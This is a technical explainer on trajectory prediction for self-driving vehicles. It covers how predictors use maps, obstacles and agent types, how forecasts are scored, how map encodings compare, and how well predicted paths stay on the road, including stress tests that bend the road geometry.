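# Context-aware trajectory prediction for pedestrians and vehicles: maps, obstacles, agent types and perception errors

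## What does a trajectory predictor do, and what can it know about the scene?

A trajectory predictor is the component of a self-driving vehicle or mobile robot that forecasts where nearby pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles will be over the next few seconds. These road users are called agents, and the vehicle or robot making the forecast is called the ego vehicle. As Abdel Madjid, Ahmad and colleagues explain in *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (2025), a planner uses the forecasts to discard paths for the ego vehicle that might lead to a collision and to choose a safe course of action. A wrong forecast can make the vehicle brake for somebody who was never going to step into the road, or drive into space that somebody is about to occupy.

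A predictor starts from the agent's past motion. Everything else it receives is scene context: a map, nearby obstacles, the agent's type and the motion of other agents.

### From sensors to a plan

Many systems forecast in a series of separate steps. Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, which covers version 2.0.0, describes these steps for an open-source driving system. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) produce images and clouds of points. A detector lists the objects in each frame, with the position, heading, shape and class of each. The class is the agent type, such as vehicle or pedestrian. A tracker matches objects between frames, gives each one an identity number, estimates its velocity and, by default, publishes the result ten times a second. The predictor uses these tracks and the lanes of a stored map to work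 out future paths. Planning then receives the predicted objects, the obstacle points, a grid that shows blind spots, and the state of the traffic lights.

The predictor depends on every component before it. Autoware does not start the predictor if the stored map is missing. The default lidar detector keeps only objects with a confidence score of at least 0.35, so its output omits a cyclist who scores 0.3 in any frame where that happens. Unless another detector finds the cyclist, the tracker has to continue the track from its own estimate. Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, note that modular systems lose information through this kind of thresholding and filtering. They also note that some systems use no pre-surveyed map and instead estimate one from their own sensors while driving, which adds another component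 that can fail.

Newer designs give the predictor more than tracks. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data and outputs explicit objects together with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network has learned to use to summarize the scene. A decoder uses these outputs to predict how other road users will move, produce maps and generate paths for the vehicle, and a separate onboard layer checks those paths. Embeddings can in principle carry cues that a track leaves out, such as which way a person is looking. Waymo also keeps the explicit objects and road elements, partly because software can check them while the vehicle drives.

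### The task, stated formally

Write x for an agent's past states (its positions, and usually its velocities and headings, over the last few seconds) and c for the scene context. The predictor is a function f that returns k candidate futures, each with a probability:

f(x, c) = {(ŷ₁, p₁), …, (ŷₖ, pₖ)}, with p₁ + … + pₖ = 1

Each ŷ is a list of future positions at fixed time steps up to a horizon, which benchmarks set between three and eight seconds. One predicted future is rarely enough, because the same past can fit several. Abdel Madjid and colleagues give the example of a car in a lane marked for both going straight and turning left. A single forecast that averaged the two options would follow a path between them that nobody drives.

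Predictors also differ in how they treat several agents at once. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes marginal forecasts, p(s₁)p(s₂)…p(sₙ), which handle each agent's future separately, from joint forecasts, p(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ), in which one agent's future depends on another's. If two cars meet at a junction and each has an even chance of going first, multiplying the marginal forecasts gives a one-in-four chance that both go at once, while a joint forecast can put that chance close to zero.

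### A forecast without context

Constant-velocity forecasting ignores the scene. It takes the difference between the agent's two latest positions, Δ, and repeats it at each step, so the forecast moves the agent nΔ in n steps. Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019) tested it on five filmed pedestrian scenes in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, with 3.2 seconds observed and 4.8 seconds to forecast. Its forecasts were 0.39 m from the true positions on average, compared with 0.44 m and 0.45 m for the two best neural networks that gave a single forecast.

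Learned predictors have since overtaken the constant-velocity model, but Schöller and colleagues' explanation for the result still matters. The networks were given no map but learned the layout of their training scenes from the coordinates. In one scene, outside a hotel, most people walked at right angles to the usual direction in the other four. A standard recurrent network trained on those four in effect applied their context to the hotel, where its average error was 2.91 m, compared with 0.27 m for the constant-velocity model.

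A constant-velocity forecast ignores obstacles. Suppose a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s towards a wall 2 m ahead. The three-second forecast covers 4.2 m and ends 2.2 m beyond the wall. If the person instead turns at the wall and walks along it at the same speed, they end up 2.2 m along the wall, and the forecast is off by √(2.2² + 2.2²), or about 3.1 m. Analysing the person's past motion more carefully would not have helped, because it contained no information about the wall.

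### What each kind of context can exclude

A semantic map labels areas and lines by meaning, such as lane, crossing, pavement or wall. It can rule out paths in which a car cuts across a traffic island or carries straight on where the road bends. Detected obstacles rule out paths through solid objects, including those that no surveyed map could contain, such as the construction cones among Autoware's obstacle points. The agent type limits the motion itself, since a car cannot step sideways and a pedestrian does not cover 100 m in five seconds. Type also determines how the predictor should use the map, because a kerb that makes a car's path implausible does not stop a pedestrian.

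Some of these exclusions are firmer than others. A wall blocks everyone, provided the system has its position right, but traffic rules constrain only the people who follow them. Abdel Madjid and colleagues note that people speed, change lanes over solid lines, ignore stop signs, run red lights, and cross the road at undesignated places. A predictor that treats rules as physical barriers will assign zero probability to some of the situations where a forecast matters most.

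### How researchers score a forecast

The commonest measures compare the forecast ŷ with the recorded positions y over T time steps. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) · Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖

FDE = ‖ŷ − y‖ at step T

In the wall example, the FDE is 3.1 m. The ADE, computed from positions compared every half second, is only 1.1 m because the first half of the forecast was right.

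Researchers usually evaluate a predictor with k candidates by minADE and minFDE, the average and final displacement errors of the best candidate. For minADE, some choose the candidate with the closest endpoint and average the error along it, while others take the lowest average error among all candidates. The miss rate is the share of cases in which even the best candidate's error exceeds a threshold, typically 2 m. Shi and colleagues measure this error at the endpoint. *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (2020) uses the largest error along the path, so a candidate that cuts a corner by 2.5 m but ends in the right place is a miss only under this second definition.

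Off-road rate, the share of forecasts that leave the drivable area, varies even more. Imagine six candidates of twelve points each, of which one ends with three points on the pavement:

- *Context-Aware Scene Prediction Network (CASPNet)* (2022) counts whole paths, which gives one in six, or 17%.
- *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans* (2020) counts points, which gives 3 in 72, or 4%.
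- The "hard" rate in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021) counts scenarios with any off-road point, and this scenario is one.

According to Wang and colleagues, the Argoverse benchmark checks only whether the endpoint of a predicted path is on the road. A path that crosses a traffic island and returns to the road passes that check, and *GC-GAT* (2025) reports such forecasts from its own predictor. Definitions still differ, which makes off-road rates from different papers hard to compare. *Integration Matters* (2026), for example, counts the scenes in which the ego vehicle's generated path leaves the road at least once.

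The obstacle collision rate is the share of forecast paths that pass through a wall or other fixed obstacle. Rosin, Ur Rahman and Vascon (2025), in *ECAM*, check every candidate path for every pedestrian against a map of obstacles and count a collision if any forecast point lands on an obstacle. This test can miss thin walls because the points are 0.4 seconds apart, which is 56 cm at 1.4 m/s. The pedestrian in the example would have consecutive forecast points at 1.68 m and 2.24 m, and a wall 20 cm thick fits between them. The test misses the crossing unless the map also marks the ground behind the wall as closed.

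### What the best candidate hides

*Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* notes that taking the minimum error, which scores only the best candidate, avoids penalising a model for plausible futures that did not occur. If a car could have turned left but went straight on, the predictor should not be penalised for including the left turn among its candidates.

The drawback is that the other candidates can be anything without affecting the score. A predictor might give the pedestrian at the wall six equally probable candidates, one that turns along the wall exactly as the person does and five that go straight through it. Then minADE and minFDE are both zero and there is no miss, but the obstacle collision rate is 83%. A planner that used these probabilities directly would assign a five-sixths chance to the person going through the wall and treat the strip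 beside it, where the person is about to walk, as nearly free.

Some benchmarks, such as those using Brier-minFDE, add a penalty for low confidence in the best candidate. Brier-minFDE adds (1 − p)² to the error, where p is that candidate's probability. In this example, the score would be 0.69 instead of zero. It would still be 0.69 if the five wrong candidates crossed open ground, so this metric does not detect the wall either.

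*Social-Implicit* (2022) notes that one lucky outlier can produce a good score even when the other samples are far off, and *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) adds that the scores become deceptively low as k grows. Schöller and colleagues had unintentionally demonstrated this earlier. They added random noise to the direction of the constant-velocity forecast, drew 20 samples and kept the best. The final error fell from 0.83 m to 0.56 m, although the predictor had no new information about the people it was tracking.

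Rosin and colleagues show the effect in a modern network. SingularTrajectory, a diffusion model (one that refines random noise into a path step by step), had the lowest errors in their component-by-component comparison, with a minADE of 0.21 m and a minFDE of 0.32 m. But 8.36% of its candidate paths ran into obstacles, and in the worst of the five scenes about 16% did. A modified version with half the collisions scored 3 cm worse on minADE and 6 cm worse on minFDE, so ranking the two by displacement error would favor the one that collides more often.

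### Three things called a collision

The obstacle collisions counted above occur only in the forecast. People do not walk through walls, so when a predicted path crosses one, either the forecast or the map is wrong.

Papers also report collisions between two forecasts. Wang and colleagues define an overlap rate that takes one forecast per agent, the most confident or most likely, and counts the pairs that come closer than a set distance at the same moment. Timing matters because two paths can cross harmlessly if the agents arrive seconds apart. Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues (2019), in *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction*, use the word trajectory only for a path with timing. Overlap usually signals a poor forecast, because real collisions are rare in the data. It is weaker evidence of a poor forecast than a path through a wall, since two agents can really be about to collide. The result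 also depends on which forecasts are counted. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* describes some evaluations that use all k samples and others that use only the best joint sample, which it calls optimistic.

The third meaning is a real crash. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver through December 2025, with 82% to 92% fewer crashes than an average human driver over the same distance, depending on the severity counted. Crash rates also depend on perception, planning, braking and how other road users behave, so halving a predictor's obstacle collision rate does not mean that crashes will also fall by half.

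### Datasets, and the inputs they supply

Four datasets recur throughout the research. The figures are from Wang and colleagues' survey.

| Dataset | Contents | Past given | Future asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH/UCY | Pedestrians filmed by fixed cameras in Zurich and Nicosia, about 40 minutes in all | 3.2 s | 4.8 s |
| nuScenes | Vehicles and pedestrians in Boston and Singapore, 1,000 scenes of 20 s | 2 s | 6 s |
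| Argoverse 2 | Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in six US cities, 250,000 scenes of 11 s | 5 s | 6 s |
| Waymo Open Motion | Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians in US cities, about 103,000 scenes of 20 s | 1 s | 8 s |

The number of candidate forecasts also differs between benchmarks. nuScenes scores the best of 5 or 10, Waymo the best of 6, and Argoverse 2 either a single forecast or the best of 6.

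Benchmarks of this kind normally hand the predictor curated inputs, meaning tracks and maps that somebody has cleaned and corrected after the event. Curated does not mean perfect. *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* traced more than 90% of one group of off-road forecasts to errors in the dataset's own maps of the drivable area. Still, it is a much kinder diet than perception inputs, which are the tracks, types and maps that a running system produces, errors included. There a cyclist may carry the label of a pedestrian, or two people may swap identity numbers as they pass each other. Rudenko and colleagues noted in 2019 that researchers commonly assume correct track identity, and Wang and colleagues found in 2025 that most benchmarks still assume noise-free histories. (Shi and colleagues use "perception-based" more narrowly, for networks that go straight from raw sensor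 data to a forecast.)

Small errors in the input grow with the forecast horizon. Constant-velocity forecasting uses the last two positions without smoothing, so a 5 cm error in the earlier one adds 5 cm of error at each step, or 60 cm after twelve steps. A learned predictor can average out such noise over a longer history. But it also uses the agent type and the map, which have their own errors, and Wang and colleagues warn that even the best predictors can become less reliable when their inputs come from real perception.

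## How does a predictor read lanes, intersections and crossings?

A surveyed driving map is a database that stores lane centrelines and boundaries as lists of points, crossings as polygons and traffic lights as single points, along with attributes such as speed limits. A neural network takes arrays of numbers, so the designers of a predictor must choose how to convert the map, and their choice determines which facts about the road can affect the forecast. The main options are a picture, a set of line segments, a graph of connected lanes, and attention over map elements that each have their own coordinates.

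### A junction without a map

Suppose a car travelling at 8 m/s is 20 m from the stop line at a four-way junction. Its lane is marked for going straight or turning left, and a solid line separates it from a right-turn lane. At a steady speed, the car covers 40 m in the next five seconds. If it goes straight, it ends 40 m ahead. If it turns left along an arc with a 12 m radius, it ends 32 m ahead and 13 m to the left, about 15 m from the other endpoint.

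A constant-velocity forecast contains only the straight path. If half the drivers turn left and half go straight, a single averaged forecast ends midway between the two endpoints, 5 m from the left-turn path and almost 7 m from the straight one. A predictor without a map has no information about which exits exist or which ones the lane serves, so even if it outputs several candidates, it has to spread them over turning left, going straight, turning right and stopping, roughly in proportion to how often each followed similar motion in its training data.

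Schäfer, Zhao and Kummert (2023) illustrate the difference in *CASPNet++* with three forecasts for one vehicle. The first uses only the vehicle's own motion. The second also accounts for other road users, and two turning vehicles make a left turn seem possible. The third adds the map, which makes the forecast more certain.

*VectorNet* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the map and other agents improve forecasts on the first Argoverse benchmark, where models forecast three seconds of motion from the previous two. Without either, forecasts were 5.24 m off after three seconds. Adding the map reduced the error to 3.94 m, and adding the other agents as well reduced it only slightly more, to 3.84 m. On the team's in-house dataset, the map reduced the error from 1.29 m to 1.11 m, a proportionally smaller gain. That dataset contains many stationary vehicles, whereas Argoverse's creators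 selected scenes such as merges and junction crossings, where the road layout matters more.

### The map as a picture

The oldest of the four encodings is an image of the map seen from above, which is fed to a convolutional network. The network slides small filters over the pixels, and each layer combines the previous layer's outputs from neighbouring positions.

Xu, Hayet and Karamouzas (2023), in *Context-Aware Timewise VAEs for Real-Time Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, use a 224 × 224 pixel picture of the map, rotated so that the target car always faces the same way. Blue marks drivable areas and crossings, green marks road edges, and red marks lane dividers. Their predictor, ContextVAE, condenses the picture into a list of features and uses them to weight the neighbouring road users, so a nearby car in an inaccessible lane can have little influence. ContextVAE produces a forecast in under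 30 milliseconds.

Colours can overwrite each other where map elements overlap. CASPNet++, by Schäfer and colleagues, avoids this by giving each type of element its own layer, with two more layers for the direction of each lane. Lidar or radar data can also fill the layers where there is no surveyed map. Because the grid has a fixed size, the computation needed to forecast the whole scene does not depend on how many road users are present. The system ran 20 times a second in a test vehicle.

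A map image does not record which lanes connect. Where several curves cross inside a junction, the network has to work out from their shapes which one the car's lane leads into. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2020) note in *Learning Lane Graph Representations for Motion Forecasting* that lanes are long and narrow, so a network that combines square patches of pixels must process a large area beside a lane to cover a long stretch of it. The network must also learn to treat two adjacent lanes very differently depending on whether their traffic runs in the same direction.

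Gao and colleagues tested two changes on Argoverse, and using more of the car's track helped more than using finer pixels. Raising the image resolution from 100 × 100 to 400 × 400 pixels reduced the three-second error from 5.19 m to 4.94 m but took 16 times as much arithmetic. Collecting features along the car's whole observed track, instead of only at its latest position, reduced the error to 4.49 m with no increase in their count of operations.

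### The map as line segments

VectorNet skips the drawing. It cuts every lane line, crossing outline and past track into short straight pieces, called vectors. Each vector is a row of numbers:

v = [start point, end point, attributes, line number]

The attributes include the type of element and, for a lane, perhaps its speed limit. Vectors in the same line share a line number. A crossing becomes a closed chain of vectors with the type "crossing".

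A small network first combines the vectors of each line. It transforms each vector, takes the largest value of each feature across the line, and attaches the result to every vector. After three rounds of this, it condenses the line into one embedding. All the lines and tracks in the scene then exchange information through attention, and a final network turns the target car's updated embedding into a path. Gao and colleagues also trained the network to reconstruct the embeddings of hidden lines from the rest of the scene, which reduced the Argoverse error from 3.84 m to 3.67 m.

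VectorNet represents an average scene in the in-house dataset with 205 road vectors, while each frame of the picture has 160,000 pixels. On that dataset, VectorNet and the best picture-based network both had an error of 1.00 m. On Argoverse, VectorNet's error was lower, at 3.67 m against 4.49 m. VectorNet needed 0.041 billion operations for one agent, while the picture-based network needed 10.56 billion for the whole scene. VectorNet centres all coordinates on the agent it is predicting, so it has to repeat its work for every agent, but 30 agents still require only about 1.2 billion operations.

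### The map as a graph of lanes

VectorNet lets every line exchange information with every other line, and the network has to learn from the coordinates which lanes connect. LaneGCN, the predictor that Liang and colleagues built, receives the connections directly. Each short piece of centreline is a node, and links lead to its predecessor, its successor and its left and right neighbours. One layer updates all the nodes:

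Y = XW₀ + A_pre·XW_pre + A_suc·XW_suc + A_left·XW_left + A_right·XW_right

X has one row of features per node. Each A is a table for one kind of link, with a 1 wherever two nodes are linked that way, and each W holds learned weights. A node's new features combine its old ones with those of its linked nodes, and the separate weights for each kind of link keep "the lane ahead" distinct from "the lane on the left".

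In the example, the last node of the approach lane has two successors, one leading straight on and one curving left, and none leading into the arm on the right. LaneGCN counts a lane as a neighbour only if a driver can reach it without breaking traffic rules, so no link crosses the solid line either. At the stop line, this leaves two exits to consider, plus the possibility that the car stops.

The network must also pass information far enough along the lane. If nodes are 2 m long, the end of the straight path is 20 links from the car, so passing information one link per layer would take 20 layers. LaneGCN adds jumps of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 links along the lane, so two layers can cover the distance with one jump of 16 links and one of 4.

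With an ordinary graph operation, LaneGCN's minFDE over six candidates was 1.41 m on Argoverse's validation data. Adding separate link types, jumps and a shortcut that eases training reduced it to 1.10 m. LaneGCN also passes traffic information, such as that a lane is blocked, from agents to lane nodes within 7 m, then along the lane to other agents. Without this step, the error was 1.23 m. In March 2020, LaneGCN scored 1.36 m on the public test, compared with 1.55 m for a leading picture-based entry.

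Liang and colleagues also show a car that spends the two seconds of observation waiting to turn left, so its past motion gives almost no clue to its route. Other predictors' candidate trajectories scattered, and some broke traffic rules, while LaneGCN's followed the lanes.

A lane graph provides only the map features its designers include. LaneGCN used centrelines and their connections, without traffic lights, signs or crossings. *BANet* (2022) added lane boundaries. *LaneRCNN* (Zeng, Liang and colleagues, 2021) marked turning lanes and lanes facing a red light. It also built a separate graph for each agent, containing only the lanes the agent could reach within the forecast period or could have come from. These graphs exchange information through a shared map, which matters when a left-turning car should yield to oncoming traffic.

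*SemanticFormer* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) names relations most explicitly. Its graph records, for instance, that a car is on a certain piece of lane, that this piece leads into a junction connector, or that a driver may change lanes across a particular kind of marking. The system follows chains of these relations to find the routes a car is permitted to take. Adding the graph to the predictors VectorNet and LAformer reduced their average displacement errors by 5% and 4%, respectively.

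### Attention in local coordinates

Attention lets a network decide, for each agent, which parts of the map matter. It computes a query q from the car's embedding, and a key k and a value v from the embedding of each map element. The car's update z is then:

αⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σₗ exp(q·kₗ/√d)

z = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

Here d is the length of the query. For many agents at once, the matrix form is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V. VectorNet uses the same formula without the division by √d.

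The network multiplies the car's query by each lane's key to get a relevance score. The exponentials turn these scores into positive weights that add up to one. The network then averages the lanes' values using these weights and adds the result to the car's representation. Suppose the car in the example is slowing and drifting left, and the scaled scores are 3 for the left-turn lane, 2 for the lane straight on and −1 for an oncoming lane. The weights are then 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so most of the new information comes from the left-turn lane.

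A later part of the network, not these weights, produces the probability of each manoeuvre, and it can still make errors. Gao and colleagues show one case in which the correct lane received a reasonable attention score but the forecast was inaccurate.

Attention also needs to know where things are. Centring the scene on one agent means encoding it again for the next agent, and again whenever the agent moves. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Centric Trajectory Prediction*, solved this in their predictor QCNet by giving every element its own coordinates. A lane's coordinates start at the entry to its centreline and point along it. An agent has a separate set for each moment of its past. The network describes each element in its own coordinates, and describes the relation between two elements with four numbers: distance, direction, difference in heading and difference in time. It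 joins an embedding of these numbers to the lane's embedding before computing the key and the value:

k = W_K[m; r], v = W_V[m; r]

where m is the lane's embedding and r the embedding of its relative position.

In the example, the exit lane on the left starts 34 m from the car, 21° to the left, and its heading differs from the car's by 90°. The left-turn and straight-on lanes inside the junction both start at the stop line, 20 m ahead, with the same heading as the car. Their relative positions are identical, so the predictor can distinguish them only by the shape stored in each lane's embedding.

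Descriptions of this kind stay valid as the car moves, so QCNet can compute the map's embeddings in advance, share them among all agents and reuse embeddings from earlier time steps. With 50 agents, 50 past time steps and 100 map elements, encoding everything again involves up to 250,000 agent–map pairs, while encoding only the newest time step involves 5,000.

### Choosing an end point first

An encoded map still has to become a set of paths. LaneGCN produces coordinates directly, with nothing to hold them to a lane. *TNT* (2020), from researchers at Waymo and Google, first asks where the agent will end up. It splits the forecast into two parts:

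p(path | x) = Σ_τ p(τ | x) · p(path | τ, x)

Here x is the agent's past together with the scene, and τ is a possible end point, or target. The first factor covers the choice between turning and going straight, and the second covers how the agent drives there.

The method places candidate end points along lane centrelines, at least one per metre. A network scores about 1,000 of them and predicts a small offset for each, since cars rarely drive exactly on the centreline. The method keeps the 50 best end points, and a second network predicts one path to each. A third network scores the complete paths, because a likely end point may have no likely path leading to it. The method then selects paths from the highest score down, skipping near-duplicates, until it has six.

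If the car at the junction can accelerate by at most 2 m/s², it can travel up to 65 m in five seconds. Considering only reachable lanes, as Zeng and colleagues do, gives about 110 targets at 1 m spacing: 20 before the stop line and 45 on each branch. A 1 m grid over the half-circle ahead of the car would have about 6,600. The final six forecasts might be three straight on at different speeds, two left turns and one stop at the line. All six follow a lane, whereas a single averaged forecast would end midway between the branches.

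On Argoverse, the best of the 50 targets was on average 0.53 m from the true end point. Choosing six by target score alone raised this distance to 1.63 m. Scoring whole paths and removing duplicates lowered it to 1.29 m and cut the miss rate from 21.6% to 9.3%. Spacing the targets 5 m apart gave an error of 1.55 m, while reducing the spacing below 1 m brought no further improvement.

For pedestrians, *TNT* reports that targets on a square grid around the person worked much better than targets taken from the map. A crossing still enters the scene encoding and can influence the targets' scores, but it does not limit where the person may go.

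Lane-based targets depend on vehicles staying near lanes, and Xu and colleagues object that they don't always. Liang and colleagues had made the same objection to older systems that generated every path from the map. But Zeng and colleagues note that predictors with unconstrained outputs sometimes predict that cars will leave the road. A planner has to allow for a driver turning right from the wrong lane, so it seems safer to use the map to inform the scores without making it the only source of end points.

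Zhou and colleagues argue that good targets also become harder to place as the forecast gets longer and the search area grows. Their model, QCNet, therefore generates rough paths a few steps at a time, using the map again at each stage, and then refines them.

### Detail, cost and range

| Encoding | Detail lost | Computing cost | Range used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | Lane connections; anything smaller than a pixel | 10.56 billion operations per scene at 400 × 400 pixels | 152 × 96 m in CASPNet++ |
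| Line segments | Explicit lane connections | 0.041 billion operations per agent in VectorNet | 100 to 130 m across, to match the picture |
| Lane graph | Anything without a node or attribute, such as crossings in LaneGCN | Grows with the number of lane pieces and links | Map within 100 m in LaneGCN |
| Attention in local coordinates | Curves between sampled points | Grows with agents × map elements; QCNet reuses past results | 50 m per attention step in QCNet |

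Range matters because a car at 20 m/s covers 160 m in the eight seconds that models must predict on Waymo's benchmark. The ranges are design choices, and all these encodings could cover more ground with more computation. QCNet can also use some information from beyond its 50 m range, because map elements exchange information with each other before the model relates them to agents.

A larger map includes more irrelevant elements. Prutsch, Schinagl and Possegger (2026), in *Streaming Real-Time Trajectory Prediction Using Endpoint-Aware Modeling*, observe that past motion alone is a poor guide to which distant elements will matter. Many accurate predictors therefore draft a path, collect the map elements and agents near it, and revise the path, sometimes more than once. Prutsch and colleagues find that the gains are often small for the computation involved. Their own system uses the end points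 from its previous forecast to choose which areas to examine. If one candidate path for the car at the junction was a left turn, the system's next forecast takes close account of the area around that exit, including any pedestrian about to cross there.

### Which designs lead the benchmarks

Most recent leading models on Argoverse 2 use attention over line-based maps. Zhou and colleagues reported in 2023 that their model, QCNet, ranked first on both versions of Argoverse, and later work has kept much of its encoder. *QCNeXt* (2023) paired the encoder with a new decoder for joint forecasts. *DONUT* (2025) builds on QCNet and generates the future in short sections. *Mode-as-Sequence* (May 2026) still uses QCNet's encoder as its main scene encoder and describes it as one of the most effective in both research and industry. Much of the recent competition is therefore about how to turn an encoded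 scene into several good paths.

*DeMo++* (2025), one of the strongest of these designs, represents the directions an agent might take separately from its progress along them over time. It combines attention with Mamba, a type of network for processing sequences. *DeMo++* reported state-of-the-art results on Argoverse 2 in July 2025, but acknowledged that efficiency got too little attention in the design. In March 2026, Prutsch and colleagues reported the best Argoverse 2 results among predictors that carry information over from one forecast to the next, using much less computation than the multi-stage designs.

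These results do not show which method ranks first in December 2026, because teams can submit new entries at any time. The order may also be different on Waymo's leaderboard, because the two benchmarks differ in how much past motion they provide and how far ahead a model must predict.

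## Do predicted vehicle paths stay on the road, and should they always?

On standard benchmarks, the path that a predictor rates most likely nearly always stays on the road, but its other candidates stray more often. Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues found in *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* that LaneGCN's most probable path had at least one off-road point in 1% of Argoverse scenes. In *LAMP*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) checked all six candidates from five established predictors on Argoverse 2. Between 6% and 10% of those paths left the drivable area, and 30% to 34% failed a stricter test that also covers lane connections and traffic rules. These forecasts ran for six seconds, compared with three in the first study, so the paths had more time to stray.

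In *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, Rahimi and Alahi (2024) attribute off-road predictions partly to the usual training method, which corrects only the candidate path closest to the one the driver took. If the driver turned left, a candidate that goes straight across a verge gets no correction from that example.

The off-road rate also depends on whether the measurement counts only the car's centre or its whole outline. In *Ellipse Loss for Scene-Compliant Motion Prediction*, Cui, Shajari and colleagues (2020) checked each car's predicted position three seconds ahead, and counted an off-road prediction as an error only if the real car was on the road at that moment. The centre of the predicted car was off the road in 0.09% of cases, but at least one corner was off in 0.85%.

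Even an off-road rate of 1% can overstate how often a model is at fault, because map errors caused more than 90% of the off-road cases that Bahari and colleagues found in the original Argoverse scenes. If that share holds for LaneGCN, its own mistakes put the most probable path off the road in about one scene in a thousand. A rate that low leaves almost no room for improvement, but the test scenes come from the same few cities as the training data.

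### Bending the road

To get unfamiliar roads, Bahari and colleagues bent the ones they had. They turned each scene so that the car sat at the origin, facing along the x-axis, and then moved every point of the map sideways:

(x, y) → (x, y + f(x − b)), with b = 5 m and f = 0 for negative values

The first 5 m ahead of the car and everything behind it stay as they were, so the car's past motion contains no hint of the bend. The function f takes one of three shapes:

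- A smooth turn follows f(x) = a·xⁿ up to a length L, and then continues straight at the slope it has reached.
- A double turn is a smooth turn followed, a set distance later, by the same turn in the opposite direction.
- A ripple follows f(x) = A(1 − cos 2πqx), so the road swings from side to side.

With a = 0.002, n = 3 and L = 10 m, the lane shifts 2 m sideways over 10 m and then continues at 31° to its original direction. Its tightest radius is about 13 m.

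A bend is a fair test only if a car could take it. The study therefore computed the highest speed that tyre grip allows, v = √(μgR), where R is the smallest radius on the new road, g is gravitational acceleration and μ = 0.7 is the friction coefficient. For the turn above, the limit is 9.3 m/s, or about 34 km/h. If the recorded car was going faster, the study slowed its past track to this limit.

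For each scene and predictor, a search then tried up to 60 bends and kept the one that put the most forecast points off the road. The results are therefore worst cases. They give the share of scenes in which at least one drivable bend puts forecast points off the road, not the failure rate to expect in an average new town.

| Predictor | Path counted | Original scenes with an off-road point | Bent scenes with an off-road point | Share of points off-road in bent scenes |
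|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | Most probable | 1% | 66% | 23% |
| WIMP | Closest to the true path | 1% | 63% | 22% |
| DATF | Closest to the true path | 2% | 82% | 43% |
| Rule-based driver | Its only path | 0% | 0% | 0% |

WIMP uses attention over the map. DATF did worst, although its training included a term meant to keep forecasts on the road. The test was lenient on both, since only each model's best candidate forecast counted.

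The rule-based driver follows the centre of the lane, using a simple model of how a car steers. Its score of zero shows that a car could follow the new roads at the speeds given. This result is a check on the test and is only weak evidence of how well such a driver would predict how real people drive.

The bends that made LaneGCN predict off-road paths also did so for DATF in 82% of cases and for WIMP in 61%, so the failures were not specific to one network. Bahari and colleagues then searched street maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico for places that resembled the bent scenes, and found real layouts where the predicted path left the road. They show examples but give no rate, so it is unclear how common such places are.

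Bahari and colleagues suspect that predictors fail to follow the map they receive because past motion is enough to predict the future path in most training examples, so a network can score well while hardly using the map. Hallgarten, Kisa and colleagues (2023), in *Stay on Track*, tested two remedies on LaneGCN. On double turns, the network's off-road probability, which is the summed probability of all candidate paths with an off-road point, was 64%. Hiding the car's past motion in half of the training examples lowered it only to 60%, and removing past motion altogether raised it to 69%. Overreliance on past motion may well be part of the problem, but withholding it was not enough to make LaneGCN follow the map.

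Retraining on bent roads helped more. After ten more training passes over a mix of original and bent scenes, LaneGCN's predicted paths still left the road in 46% of bent scenes, down from 66%, with no loss of accuracy on the original scenes. The retraining used the same three families of bend as the test, so the benefit could be smaller on other road shapes.

### A penalty for the part outside

Another remedy is to make leaving the road costly during training. Cui and colleagues did this by drawing each predicted position onto the map as a blurred ellipse and penalising whatever part of it fell outside the drivable area. They divided the map into cells 16 cm wide and set D to 1 for drivable cells and 0 for the rest. The training loss, the number that training tries to reduce, became:

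loss = accuracy loss + λ · Σᵢ Σₜ Iᵢₜ · Σ_cells G(cell) · (1 − D(cell))

The sums run over vehicles i, time steps t and map cells. G is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) density centred on the predicted car and aligned with its heading. Its standard deviations are l/√2 along the car and w/√2 across it, where l and w are the car's length and width. G is zero beyond one standard deviation, outside an ellipse that passes through the car's four corners. For a car 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide, the ellipse extends up to 37 cm beyond each side, so the penalty starts slightly before a wheel reaches the verge.

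The switch I is 1 if the real car was on the road at that moment and 0 if it was not. Without it, training would penalize correct forecasts of cars parked on the verge.

Cui and colleagues tested the loss on recordings from several North American cities, using a network that detects vehicles in lidar data and forecasts three seconds ahead. At the three-second mark, the share of predicted cars with a corner off the road fell from 0.85% to 0.49%, while the displacement error rose only from 0.84 m to 0.85 m. Without the cut-off, G extended without limit and only 0.14% of cars had a corner off the road, but the error doubled to 1.72 m because the penalty kept pushing cars towards the middle of the road, where real drivers often aren't.

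Ellipse loss has a blind spot. Once the whole ellipse lies off the road, moving it slightly changes nothing in the sum, so training gets no indication of which way the road is. Rahimi and Alahi avoid this by using distance instead:

off-road loss = (1/M) · Σₘ Σₜ max(φ(yₘₜ) + margin, 0)

Here φ is the distance from a predicted point to the edge of the drivable area, positive outside and negative inside. The penalty grows with distance and applies to all M candidates, including those that ordinary training leaves uncorrected. On Argoverse 2, the penalty reduced this off-road measure for the predictor Wayformer from 0.68 to 0.28 without affecting minADE.

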